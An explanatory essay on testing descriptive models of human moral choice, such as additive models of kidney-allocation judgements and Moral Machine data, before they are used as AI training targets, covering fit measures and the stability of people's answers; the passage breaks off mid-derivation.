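# Testing models of human moral choice before training AI systems on them

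## What a model of moral choice is and how it becomes a training target

A descriptive model of moral choice is a formula or computer program that predicts what people will choose, or judge to be right, when things they care about conflict. What they ought to choose is a separate question. Psychologists build these models to learn how people weigh, for example, harm to a stranger against money for themselves. Computer scientists also use them as training targets, which are whatever an AI system is optimised to match or score well on. These models are appealing as targets because nobody has written down moral principles that everyone accepts, but millions of people have answered moral questions on the internet, and a model that predicts their answers could be used in their place when there is no time to ask them.

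Whether a model can stand in for people depends on how it works and what its builders have checked, so it helps to examine one model in detail.

### A choice between two patients

Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one is available. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people questions of this kind, with 60 questions per session over three to five sessions. Each question was a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two descriptions and picks one. The descriptions covered eight features of each patient: child dependents, life years gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity level, expected weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the immune system rejects the kidney.

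The table shows one pair from the study. The weights are made up, to show the arithmetic.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight per unit | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Life years gained | 10 | 15 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Drinks per day | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Obesity level (0 underweight, 1 normal, 4 morbidly obese) | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
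| Weekly work hours | 40 | 30 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Years waiting | 9 | 7 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Rejection risk (%) | 2 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | | −0.54 |

The standard model is additive. It takes the difference between the patients on each feature, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

$$D = \sum_k w_k (A_k - B_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$, and $D$ is A's lead over B. Each weight is a parameter, a number that researchers estimate from data. With these weights, $D = -0.54$, so the model ranks B above A.

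People do not always pick the option that scores higher, so a second step turns the lead into a probability:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D}}$$

This is the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter $\beta$, choice consistency, is how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher score. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1 + e^{0.54})$, or about 37%. A more consistent person with the same weights and $\beta = 3$ would choose A only 17% of the time, and someone with $\beta = 0.2$ would choose it 47% of the time, close to a coin toss. Because $\beta$ multiplies every weight, only the products of $\beta$ and the weights can be estimated from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

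Part of the model's appeal is that its weights can be read as exchange rates. In the table, one past violent crime lowers a patient's score as much as losing five life years. But the additive form also makes the strong assumptions that a fourth child counts as much as a first and that the value of a life year does not depend on whether the patient has children.

The obesity row shows how this can go wrong. Keswani and colleagues designed the pair so that four features favour each patient, which is true only if normal weight counts in A's favour. The linear penalty on obesity instead gives B a higher score for being underweight. A single coefficient cannot rank normal weight above both underweight and obese.

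### Estimating the weights and testing them

Researchers usually find the weights by maximum likelihood: they look for the values that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If $p_t$ is the model's probability of A on question $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 when the person chose A and 0 when the person chose B, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_t p_t^{\,y_t} (1 - p_t)^{1 - y_t}$$

Suppose the participant gave the kidney to B. Under the weights in the table (with $\beta = 1$), that answer had a probability of 0.63, which is the factor it contributes to the likelihood. If the penalty for violent crime were doubled, A would score 0.46 higher than B, and the factor would drop to 0.39. This answer therefore favours the lighter penalty, though other answers may favour the heavier one. When the score is additive, the logarithm of the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one,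 so a computer can easily fit a separate model for each of a million people.

The fit of a model is how closely it reproduces the data used to estimate its parameters. A tougher check is how well it predicts held-out data, which are answers the researchers set aside for testing. Keswani and colleagues trained their individual models on 80% of each participant's answers and tested them on the other 20%. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used a 70–30 split, repeated 20 times, and found that a plain logistic model predicted about 90% of held-out kidney choices in one small study and 89% in another. These are good results, but the held-out questions came from the same questionnaire as the training questions.

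### Other kinds of model

The additive model has several competitors, and they disagree about what happens between reading the question and answering it.

Harm-aversion models come from experiments with real stakes. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe a task in which people choose between more money for themselves and fewer electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. The main parameter is an exchange rate between money and pain, estimated separately for one's own pain and the stranger's. A logistic rule with parameter $\beta$ converts the values of the options into choice probabilities. On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves.

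Processing-tree models represent an answer as the end of a branching path and estimate the probability of each branch. The CNI model, for example, has branches for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction.

Heuristic models assume that people simplify. Cousins and colleagues point to participants in the kidney study who cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and to others who counted how many features favoured each side. In the table, both patients have children, so the dependents row drops out for the first group, A moves ahead by 0.26, and the prediction flips to 56% for A. For the second group, the count is tied at four each and favours neither patient.

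In evidence-accumulation models (drift-diffusion is the best known), noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. These models predict both which option is chosen and how long the choice takes, and fitting them normally requires response times.

Finally, researchers can fit a language model to human answers. The model takes each case as text, so nobody has to list the case's features in advance. Keswani and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Centaur, a much larger model trained on records of many psychology experiments, extends the approach to human behaviour in general.

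### Three ways into training

When training an AI system, developers can use a descriptive model as the reward itself, as the assumption that lets them infer a reward from human choices, or as a substitute for people who rate the system's outputs.

The early proposals used the model's score directly to make the decision. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and fitted an additive model to each person, with a bell-curve rule in place of the logistic one. They then averaged the weights over everyone. Their system picks the option with the highest average score in each new dilemma, and they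 proved that many standard voting rules would accept the same winner under this model.

But each voter supplied only about 14 answers to fit a model with 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 may not be enough. Their headline result on the real data, 98.2% accuracy with two options, measures how often the averaged model agrees with a vote among the individual models. It could not measure agreement with the voters' collective decision, because nobody knew what that would have been.

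In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) addressed the limited data with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution for that person's group, so other people's answers help estimate each individual's weights. It also replaces the site's twenty characters with more abstract features such as "old" or "doctor". They trained the model on a respondent's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128, while a version that treated each person in isolation did not improve.

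In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used human choices to break the ties. They asked 289 people to compare eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health, and estimated a Bradley-Terry score for each profile. In simulations, patients with the highest-scoring profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring one. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using the scores in a real exchange.

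Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these scores as weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. A choice probability measures how lopsided the answers are, and people can agree almost unanimously about a small difference. The objection seems logically right to me, but Freedman and colleagues had a decent reply for their own case. They swapped in evenly spaced weights with the same ranking and the matches barely changed, so the order was nearly all that mattered for breaking ties.

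Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, such as "helping a friend", and presented it as descriptive. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) then used Delphi's scores for how acceptable an action is as a "value prior", which steers agents that learn to play text games towards socially acceptable actions. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, had already made a model's output part of the reward itself. Their agents earned one reward for progress in the game and another from a model that classifies text as normative or not.

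Developers also use the descriptive model, though less visibly, when they infer a reward from human choices. This is a form of value learning, which means working out what people want from their behaviour or judgements so that an AI system can pursue it. People compare two responses from a language model, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores outputs to guide training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the reward model as a neural network that maps text to a single number, and pairwise human preferences as the standard data. To fit this network, developers commonly assume that people choose by the logistic rule above, with the network's score in place of the weighted sum. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but its usual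 form keeps the same rule.

Keswani and colleagues also used the kidney data this way in 2025, adapting direct preference optimisation to their participants' choices and training a small neural network for each person. Cousins and colleagues criticise tools of this kind for assuming that a model class fixed in advance can predict human decisions accurately. The assumption isn't visible in the finished system, so it is easy to forget that it was a psychological claim.

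When a model replaces human raters, the training loop may no longer include people, as in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). A small language model, Gemma-4 4B, writes arguments about dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables*, then judges its own arguments in pairs, and its verdicts are used as the reward. A logic solver first confirms that the duties in each dilemma conflict, because otherwise the model could earn reward with an easy compromise. The judge rated argument quality much as human annotators did, which supports using it in their place. But a judge can agree with people about which argument is better made and still disagree with them about what to do. According to the paper's subtitle, the training left models "decisive but pliable".

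### Why a training target has to meet a higher standard

A model that summarises an experiment needs to be accurate only on the questions in that experiment. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, co-creator of the Moral Machine, described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues started from the idea that the data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". They note that a car on the road can meet an unlimited number of situations. Their model will return a score for every one of them.

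In the kidney-exchange study, the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness has a score of 1, while the scores of the other seven profiles add up to about 0.48. An algorithm that maximised the total score, without first fixing the number of transplants, would give one kidney to that patient rather than save seven people, one from each of the other profiles. No participant expressed that preference, because every question compared one patient with one other. The scores were no less accurate as a summary of the survey, but they had no bearing on choices between different numbers of patients, so Freedman and colleagues used them only to break ties.

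Delphi matched 92.8% of held-out judgements, a strong result, but the held-out items came from the same collection as the training items. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The public was later able to ask Delphi its own questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* records that Delphi found it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and wasteful to spend $15 billion. It seems unlikely that many of the crowdworkers had been asked about spending either amount.

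More data of the same kind may not fix this. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, observe that standard experiments in moral psychology often identify principles that influence judgement, but the findings fail to carry over to situations where those principles conflict. Those are the situations for which anybody would want a moral training target. *MoralReason* (2025) makes such extrapolation its explicit goal. It extends 680 human-annotated scenarios and trains language-model agents to handle cases that differ systematically from the training data. Its agents learn to apply a chosen ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, so the target is not simply what most people would pick. A model of what people would pick succeeds on new cases only if people would actually answer as it predicts, and a good score on the old questionnaire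 is only indirect evidence that they would.

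## Why a close fit is weak evidence

An additive model that reproduces nine in ten of a person's kidney choices might have reproduced nine in ten of almost any answers. Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that psychologists gave theories credit for fitting data closely, though a close fit alone deserves very little. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was likely beforehand. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

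A textbook chapter, *Model Comparison*, recalls a 1976 spoof in which "Sue Do Nihm" announced a law that the felt strength of a stimulus is always a polynomial function of its intensity. With enough terms, a polynomial passes exactly through any set of points, so no experiment could have contradicted the law. Between the points the curve swings wildly because it fits the random noise in the measurements as closely as the real trend, which statisticians call overfitting.

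The obesity scale in the kidney study allows a more persuasive test. Suppose respondents answer two questions in which the patients differ only in weight. One compares a normal-weight patient (coded 1) with an underweight patient (0), and the other compares a normal-weight patient with a morbidly obese patient (4). Most people would expect respondents to favour the normal-weight patient both times, but a model with a single coefficient for the obesity scale cannot fit that result. If 90 of 100 respondents chose the normal-weight patient each time, the data would firmly rule out a linear effect. These two questions test the linearity assumption more stringently than dozens of questions in which the patients' weight hardly matters.

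### How many answer patterns an additive model can match

For the additive model, a theorem gives the number of outcomes it can fit. Each kidney question yields eight differences between patient A and patient B, which together mark a point in eight-dimensional space. A set of weights reproduces all of a person's answers if the flat surface where $D = 0$ has every "A" question on one side and every "B" question on the other. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted the answer patterns for which such a surface exists. With $p$ questions and $N$ features, the number is

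$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one question at a time. If some weights fit all the earlier answers and score the new pair as an exact tie, a small change to those weights can produce either answer, so the old pattern extends to two new ones. Otherwise, it extends to only one. Requiring a tie leaves one fewer free weight, so $C(p, N-1)$ of the old patterns extend to two, and $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$. Applying this relation repeatedly gives the formula.

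For the eight kidney features it gives these numbers:

| Questions | Possible answer patterns | Patterns that some weighting matches perfectly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 100% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 50% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 781,312 | 4.7% |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 783,405,424 | about 7 in ten billion |

Someone who answered 16 questions by tossing a coin would have an even chance of looking like a perfectly consistent additive moral reasoner. After 60 questions, the chance is negligible. Perfection is a strict standard, though. Allowing six misses in 60, which is 90% accuracy, raises the share to at most 4%. (That ceiling comes from multiplying the perfect patterns by the number of ways to change up to six answers. It counts many patterns more than once, so the true share is probably much lower.)

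At the other end of the table, voters in the Moral Machine study by Noothigattu and colleagues gave about 14 answers each, and each voter's model has 23 weights. With fewer questions than weights, the theorem shows that the model can perfectly match any of the 16,384 possible answer patterns, so a close fit to an individual voter's answers carries no information. Many different weightings will match the same answers but predict different choices in the next dilemma. Cover found that such ambiguity is likely unless the number of training examples exceeds twice the number of weights, which is the model's capacity.

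The theorem assumes that the questions are in general position, meaning that no eight or fewer of the difference lists are linearly dependent. Real questionnaires break this assumption. For example, one of the two obesity questions has a list of differences that is −3 times the other's, so the model can produce only two of the four possible answer pairs. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, note that Cover's approach has proved hard to extend to structured data.

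The count also treats every answer pattern as equally probable. The pattern recognition essay *Curse of dimensionality*, from 37steps, considers this assumption so unrealistic that it makes the theory almost useless in practice. That is too harsh here, since the count does reveal when a questionnaire is too short to test anything. But people don't decide who gets a kidney at random. Most presumably favor patients with more life years to gain and fewer violent crimes, and many ways of deciding would lead to answers that an additive model matches closely. A close fit to 60 answers therefore rules out random choice, which nobody thought likely, but may not rule out the serious alternatives.

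### Scores that allow for flexibility

The most direct remedy is held-out likelihood, which scores each held-out answer by the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Unlike accuracy, this score depends on the model's confidence. A wrong prediction loses 0.7 points if made with 51% confidence and 4.6 if made with 99%. *Model Comparison* demonstrates the benefit with noisy data from a cubic curve. As the fitted polynomial gains terms, its error on the training points keeps falling, but its error on held-out points falls only until about the cubic and then rises sharply.

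Leave-one-out scoring takes the idea to its limit: fit the model to all the answers but one, predict that one, and repeat for every answer. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates predictive performance without holding anything back:

$$\text{AIC} = -2 \ln L + 2k$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, $k$ is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. Adding a ninth feature to the kidney model would improve the score only if it raised $\ln L$ by more than one. But some parameters add more freedom than others, as *Half of a parameter* explains. A weight that can take any value adds more freedom than a weight that must stay close to zero. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, therefore replaces $k$ with an effective number of parameters, calculated from how much the probability of each answer varies across the parameter values that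 are credible given the data.

All of these scores estimate how well the model would predict more answers of the same kind. The prior predictive distribution instead shows what the model predicts before it is fitted to any data. To produce it, researchers draw parameter values from the range they considered reasonable beforehand and simulate answers from each draw. The probability of the real answers under this procedure is the model's marginal likelihood, and the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor. The marginal likelihood automatically penalizes flexibility, because a flexible model has to spread its probability over more patterns. If an error-free additive rule assigned equal probability to each of the 783,405,424 patterns in the table, each pattern would be about 1.5 billion times as probable as it is under coin-tossing.

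A model may exclude many outcomes and still face an easy test if nobody expected those outcomes. Before the results come in, researchers can write down a *data prior*, the set of outcomes they consider plausible. The test is strong if the model would fail on some of them. For example, life years might plausibly count for more when a patient has children. An additive model cannot represent that, but if the two patients in each question differed in only one feature, people who thought this way would still always choose the patient with more life years, and the model would pass.

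Veksler, Myers and Gluck (2015) proposed measuring a model's flexibility by the proportion of all possible data patterns it can predict, a method called model flexibility analysis. The last column of the table is a measure of this kind. In *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) object that this proportion is not a reliable guide to complexity, even for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other and so cannot be the more complex one. The kidney model has a related problem. Once choices follow the logistic rule, every answer pattern has some probability, so in a sense the model can produce all of them.

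Evans and colleagues recommend cross-validation, Bayes factors or normalised maximum likelihood. The last of these divides the model's best fit to the real data by the sum of its best fits to all the data sets that might have occurred. These methods also have faults. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro (2019) recalls finding the same error in a version of minimum description length, a close relative of normalised maximum likelihood, when it was applied to nested models. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) prefer to assess how well a model fits diverse patterns of data, and they too reject the idea that counting parameters is enough.

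Which model appears to fit better can depend on the measure used. In *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019) compared a one-parameter model and a five-parameter model on an artificial example with ten experimental conditions. The five-parameter model had the better correlation with the data and the better likelihood, but the one-parameter model had the lower average error and the better AIC. They advise researchers to choose and justify a measure before seeing the data.

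### The best model available may still be wrong

AIC, WAIC and Bayes factors rank models against one another. None of them sets a threshold for adequate fit, so the top-ranked model may still fit poorly. Likewise, fitting a single model shows which of the available parameter values are "less bad" than the others, but all of them may be poor (Kruschke, 2013, *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*).

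A posterior predictive check examines one model on its own. The posterior is the distribution of parameter values that remain credible after fitting. Researchers draw values from it, simulate a set of answers from each draw, and compare the simulated answers with the real ones on some feature that matters to them.

Suppose 100 people answer each of the two obesity questions, and 90 choose the normal-weight patient in each. No single obesity weight can fit both results, so maximum likelihood gives a compromise of about −0.35. The model then predicts that 41% will choose normal over underweight and 74% will choose normal over morbidly obese. Surveys simulated from the model would vary by a few points around those figures and almost never come near 90%. Yet if body weight mattered in only a few of a survey's questions, this error would barely reduce overall accuracy.

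Posterior predictive checks are lenient because they compare the model with the same answers used to fit it. They also find only the failures that someone thinks to look for.

### What simple models missed in the Moral Machine

A very large data set allows a more systematic search. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15,226,477 Moral Machine judgements in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They started with three logistic models. The "utilitarian" model gave each of the twenty types of character a value and added up the values on each side. The "deontological" model had only two penalties, one for swerving and one for pedestrians crossing illegally. The hybrid model combined the two and had 22 parameters.

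They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. They trained all the models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | AIC per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 1.052 |
| Hybrid after four rounds of revision | 76.8% | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.999 |
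| Lookup table | 80.4% | n/a |

The lookup table predicts the majority answer to each dilemma. It takes those answers from the same data it is predicting, so its score is a generous upper limit on a model's score. The gap between that limit and 100% comes from people disagreeing with one another or with their own earlier answers.

In the AIC column, the penalty for complexity has little effect at this scale. Two points for each of 3,000 parameters, spread over 15 million judgements, add about 0.0004 per judgement, whereas the network's advantage over the hybrid was 0.053.

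Researchers usually look for what a model lacks in the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. Here the worst case was a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The hybrid had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues attributed the odd result to noise. Ordinary sampling noise could hardly produce so large a difference in a sample of 649, and a recording fault seems more likely. Either way, the error was in the data rather than the model.

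They therefore compared the hybrid with the network instead of with the raw answers. If the answers are a true tendency plus noise, the average squared gap between a model and the answers equals the average squared gap between the model and the true tendency, plus the variance of the noise. Comparing the model with the network replaces the noise with the network's own error, which shrinks as data accumulate. With enough data, the network is a better standard of comparison than the raw answers. On small samples the network did worse than the simple models, so this method would not have helped in a study the size of the kidney survey.

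The largest gaps between the hybrid's predictions and people's choices now had an obvious pattern. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill humans who were crossing illegally, or swerve and kill animals that were crossing legally. The hybrid predicted that 70% of people would let the humans die, but only 30% did. The prediction was too high because the hybrid's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between humans and animals. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the circumstances, then rules for other contrasts such as young against old, and finally combinations of up to three conditions.

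This work raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. But a car that followed the original hybrid model's majority predictions would have killed jaywalkers to spare animals, which most respondents opposed. This mistake barely lowered the model's average accuracy.

The researchers tested three of the patterns they had found this way in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants. People choosing between a human and a dog saved a criminal 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and the difference was significant in all 18 comparisons. The second pattern, that people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them, held up in three of the four cases where the researchers expected it. The third, about who gets the benefit of the doubt when there is no crossing signal, appeared in all four.

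### Whether a score should decide

Researchers used the network to find the failures, but they had to work out for themselves what the failures had in common. Navarro doubts that statistics can replace this kind of judgement, particularly when every candidate model is wrong in some systematic way. One of Navarro's examples can be adapted to moral choice. Suppose one theory holds that a person always saves a human before an animal, and a rival says only that the person does so with some fixed probability, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the person saves the animal first just once in 1,000 choices, the first theory gives the data a probability of zero and the second gives it about one in a million. The Bayes factor in favour of the second theory is then infinite, although the first is almost exactly right. Navarro calls the example silly, since any sensible theory would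 allow for slips. The worry is that real comparisons also depend on assumptions of this kind, which researchers add to make a theory computable and don't much believe.

Navarro's more telling example uses real data, in which people rated the similarity of nine items that varied in shape and colour. The best statistical criterion available selected a four-dimensional map of the ratings, but models that used this map did very badly at accounting for how people sorted the same items into categories. The models needed a six-dimensional map, with separate dimensions for features such as "circle or not". Testing the four-dimensional map on held-out similarity ratings would not have revealed the problem. Navarro would rather check whether a model reproduces the main qualitative patterns in the data under most of its parameter values.

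Evans (2020) replies in *What factors are most important in finding the best model of a psychological process?* that a good explanation has to account for all the data, and that only quantitative methods weigh every trend at once. Which patterns stand out in a graph depends on how the data are plotted. Evans and colleagues had compared two theories of how people decide which way a cloud of dots is moving. One theory looked somewhat better on two commonly plotted trends, but the other was clearly better on the full distribution of choices and response times. Evans also refuses to separate core assumptions from ancillary ones, because researchers could then make a theory fit any data by blaming every failure on an ancillary assumption.

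A later case gives some support to both Navarro and Evans. A well-known comparison had favoured the theory that visual memory stores an item completely or not at all. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, reanalysed it and found that several of the experiments could not have distinguished between the theories. The result reversed after they tested the auxiliary assumptions, as Evans recommends. As Navarro would expect, the original scores had misled careful researchers.

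Evans seems right about assumptions when a model is used as a training target. A psychologist can treat the linear obesity weight as a convenience and ignore it, but a system trained on the model's score will learn to favour underweight patients along with everything else the score rewards. Navarro has the stronger argument about new contexts, because a comparison across all existing data cannot include answers that nobody has collected.

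## Whether people give the same moral answer twice

The Moral Machine lookup table mispredicted about 20% of judgements. The data don't show how many of these errors arose because people disagreed with one another, and how many because the same person might answer differently a second time. Only asking people the same question more than once can separate the two. It also shows the limit on how accurate any model can be, so researchers should do it before fitting one.

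### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a person sees the same two kidney patients many times and picks patient B 85% of the time, with nothing in the question to explain the exceptions. A model that sees only the question has to treat every presentation alike. Its best strategy is to predict B every time, which makes it right 85% of the time in the long run. More features or a larger network won't help. The model could beat 85% only by luck on a short test, or by using information from outside the question, such as the date. (If the person switched from A to B after the first session, a model that knew the session could be right every time.)

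Over many questions, the ceiling is the average of these percentages. The shortfall from 100% is the Bayes error, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write as

$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(\eta, 1 - \eta)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the answer to a given question is A.

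The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than retest agreement, which is how often a person's two answers to the same question match. For the person above, two answers match with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%. A model that imitated the person's inconsistency by predicting B at random 85% of the time would also be right 74.5% of the time, while a model that always predicted B would be right 85% of the time.

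Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from a limited number of repeats, and with only a few, people look more stable than they are. When a question is presented twice, the more frequent answer makes up either all of the responses or half of them. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives the same answer both times in half of such pairs, so their measured stability averages 75%, although their true stability is 50%. The table gives the average measured stability for three people.

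| Real share of usual answer | 2 repeats | 6 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 76% | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| 85% | 87% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Ushio and colleagues prove that the average error always makes people look more stable than they are. The error shrinks quickly with more repeats when a person clearly favors one answer, but slowly when the person is close to 50–50. The proof assumes the repeats are independent, but a participant who remembers the earlier answer and copies it will look even more stable.

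### Ten sessions of kidney questions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions per session. They ran two studies, one describing patients by four features and the other by five. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 for the second. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers intended three pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

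On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. They did so 90% of the time on the one pair that really divided people in the first study, and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial pairs in the second. In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

One controversial pair of patients shows the difference between people disagreeing with each other and a person changing their own answer. Patient A received 53% of the answers and patient B 47%, but participants made their own usual choice 86% of the time on average. A single model for everyone could therefore predict at most 53% of the answers on this pair, while a separate model for each person could predict about 86%.

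Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. When Boerstler and colleagues excluded quick responses, stability stayed about the same. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6). The best predictor of stability was the gap between the two patients' total scores under the participant's own fitted weights. On the controversial pairs, the rank correlation between this gap and stability was 0.54. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain the changed answers, since people were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed on all five.

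Almost any sensible weights predict the same answer to an easy question, so most of the information about how a person trades one feature against another comes from close calls. People are also least consistent on close calls, which makes a model harder to fit.

The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers leave the weights uncertain. To measure how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, and models from two sessions with the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs. The researchers interpreted the difference between 89% and 80% as evidence that people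 change how they decide. But the simulated participants never made mistakes in applying their rule. A person with fixed weights who made an ordinary number of mistakes would also produce session models that agreed less than 89% of the time, so this comparison can't show whether people changed their rule or applied the same rule inconsistently.

### The larger kidney study

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design in their kidney study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats, and each appeared twice per session. In the two easiest of these repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, including the pair worked through earlier, four features favoured each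 patient.

Response stability is the share of presentations on which a person gave their more frequent answer:

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

Response stability runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose B eight times scores 0.8. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder pairs. Because each pair was shown only six to ten times, the real figure for the hardest ones is probably somewhat above 20%. Participants whose fitted models used more features were less stable, as were those who took longer to answer.

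Model stability compares the models fitted to two of a person's sessions. Keswani and colleagues had both models predict 10,000 random pairs and corrected their agreement for chance:

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Models agreed less when more time had passed between their sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

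The researchers split participants at the median on each measure. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable, with 49 and 55 in the mixed groups. Small neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

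The ceiling may explain much of that difference. If one person keeps to their usual answer 95% of the time and another 80%, perfect models of the two will differ by 15 points in accuracy. A second result is harder to explain this way. When the researchers trained a network on one session of a doubly unstable participant and tested it on later sessions, its error rate rose as more questions went by, for three of the four sessions used for training. Slips at a constant rate would have kept the error rate flat, so these people's choices were drifting in some way.

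### Slips, fatigue, simpler rules and changes of mind

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a way to separate slips from real changes, developed for choices between gambles. It treats a reversal within one short session as a slip, and allows a person's true preference to change between sessions. Suppose people slip on 10% of presentations. Two answers from the same session will then disagree 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). If preferences never change, answers from different sessions will also disagree 18% of the time. If they disagree 26% of the time instead, and $c$ is the share of cases in which the preference has really changed, then

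$$0.18(1 - c) + 0.82c = 0.26$$

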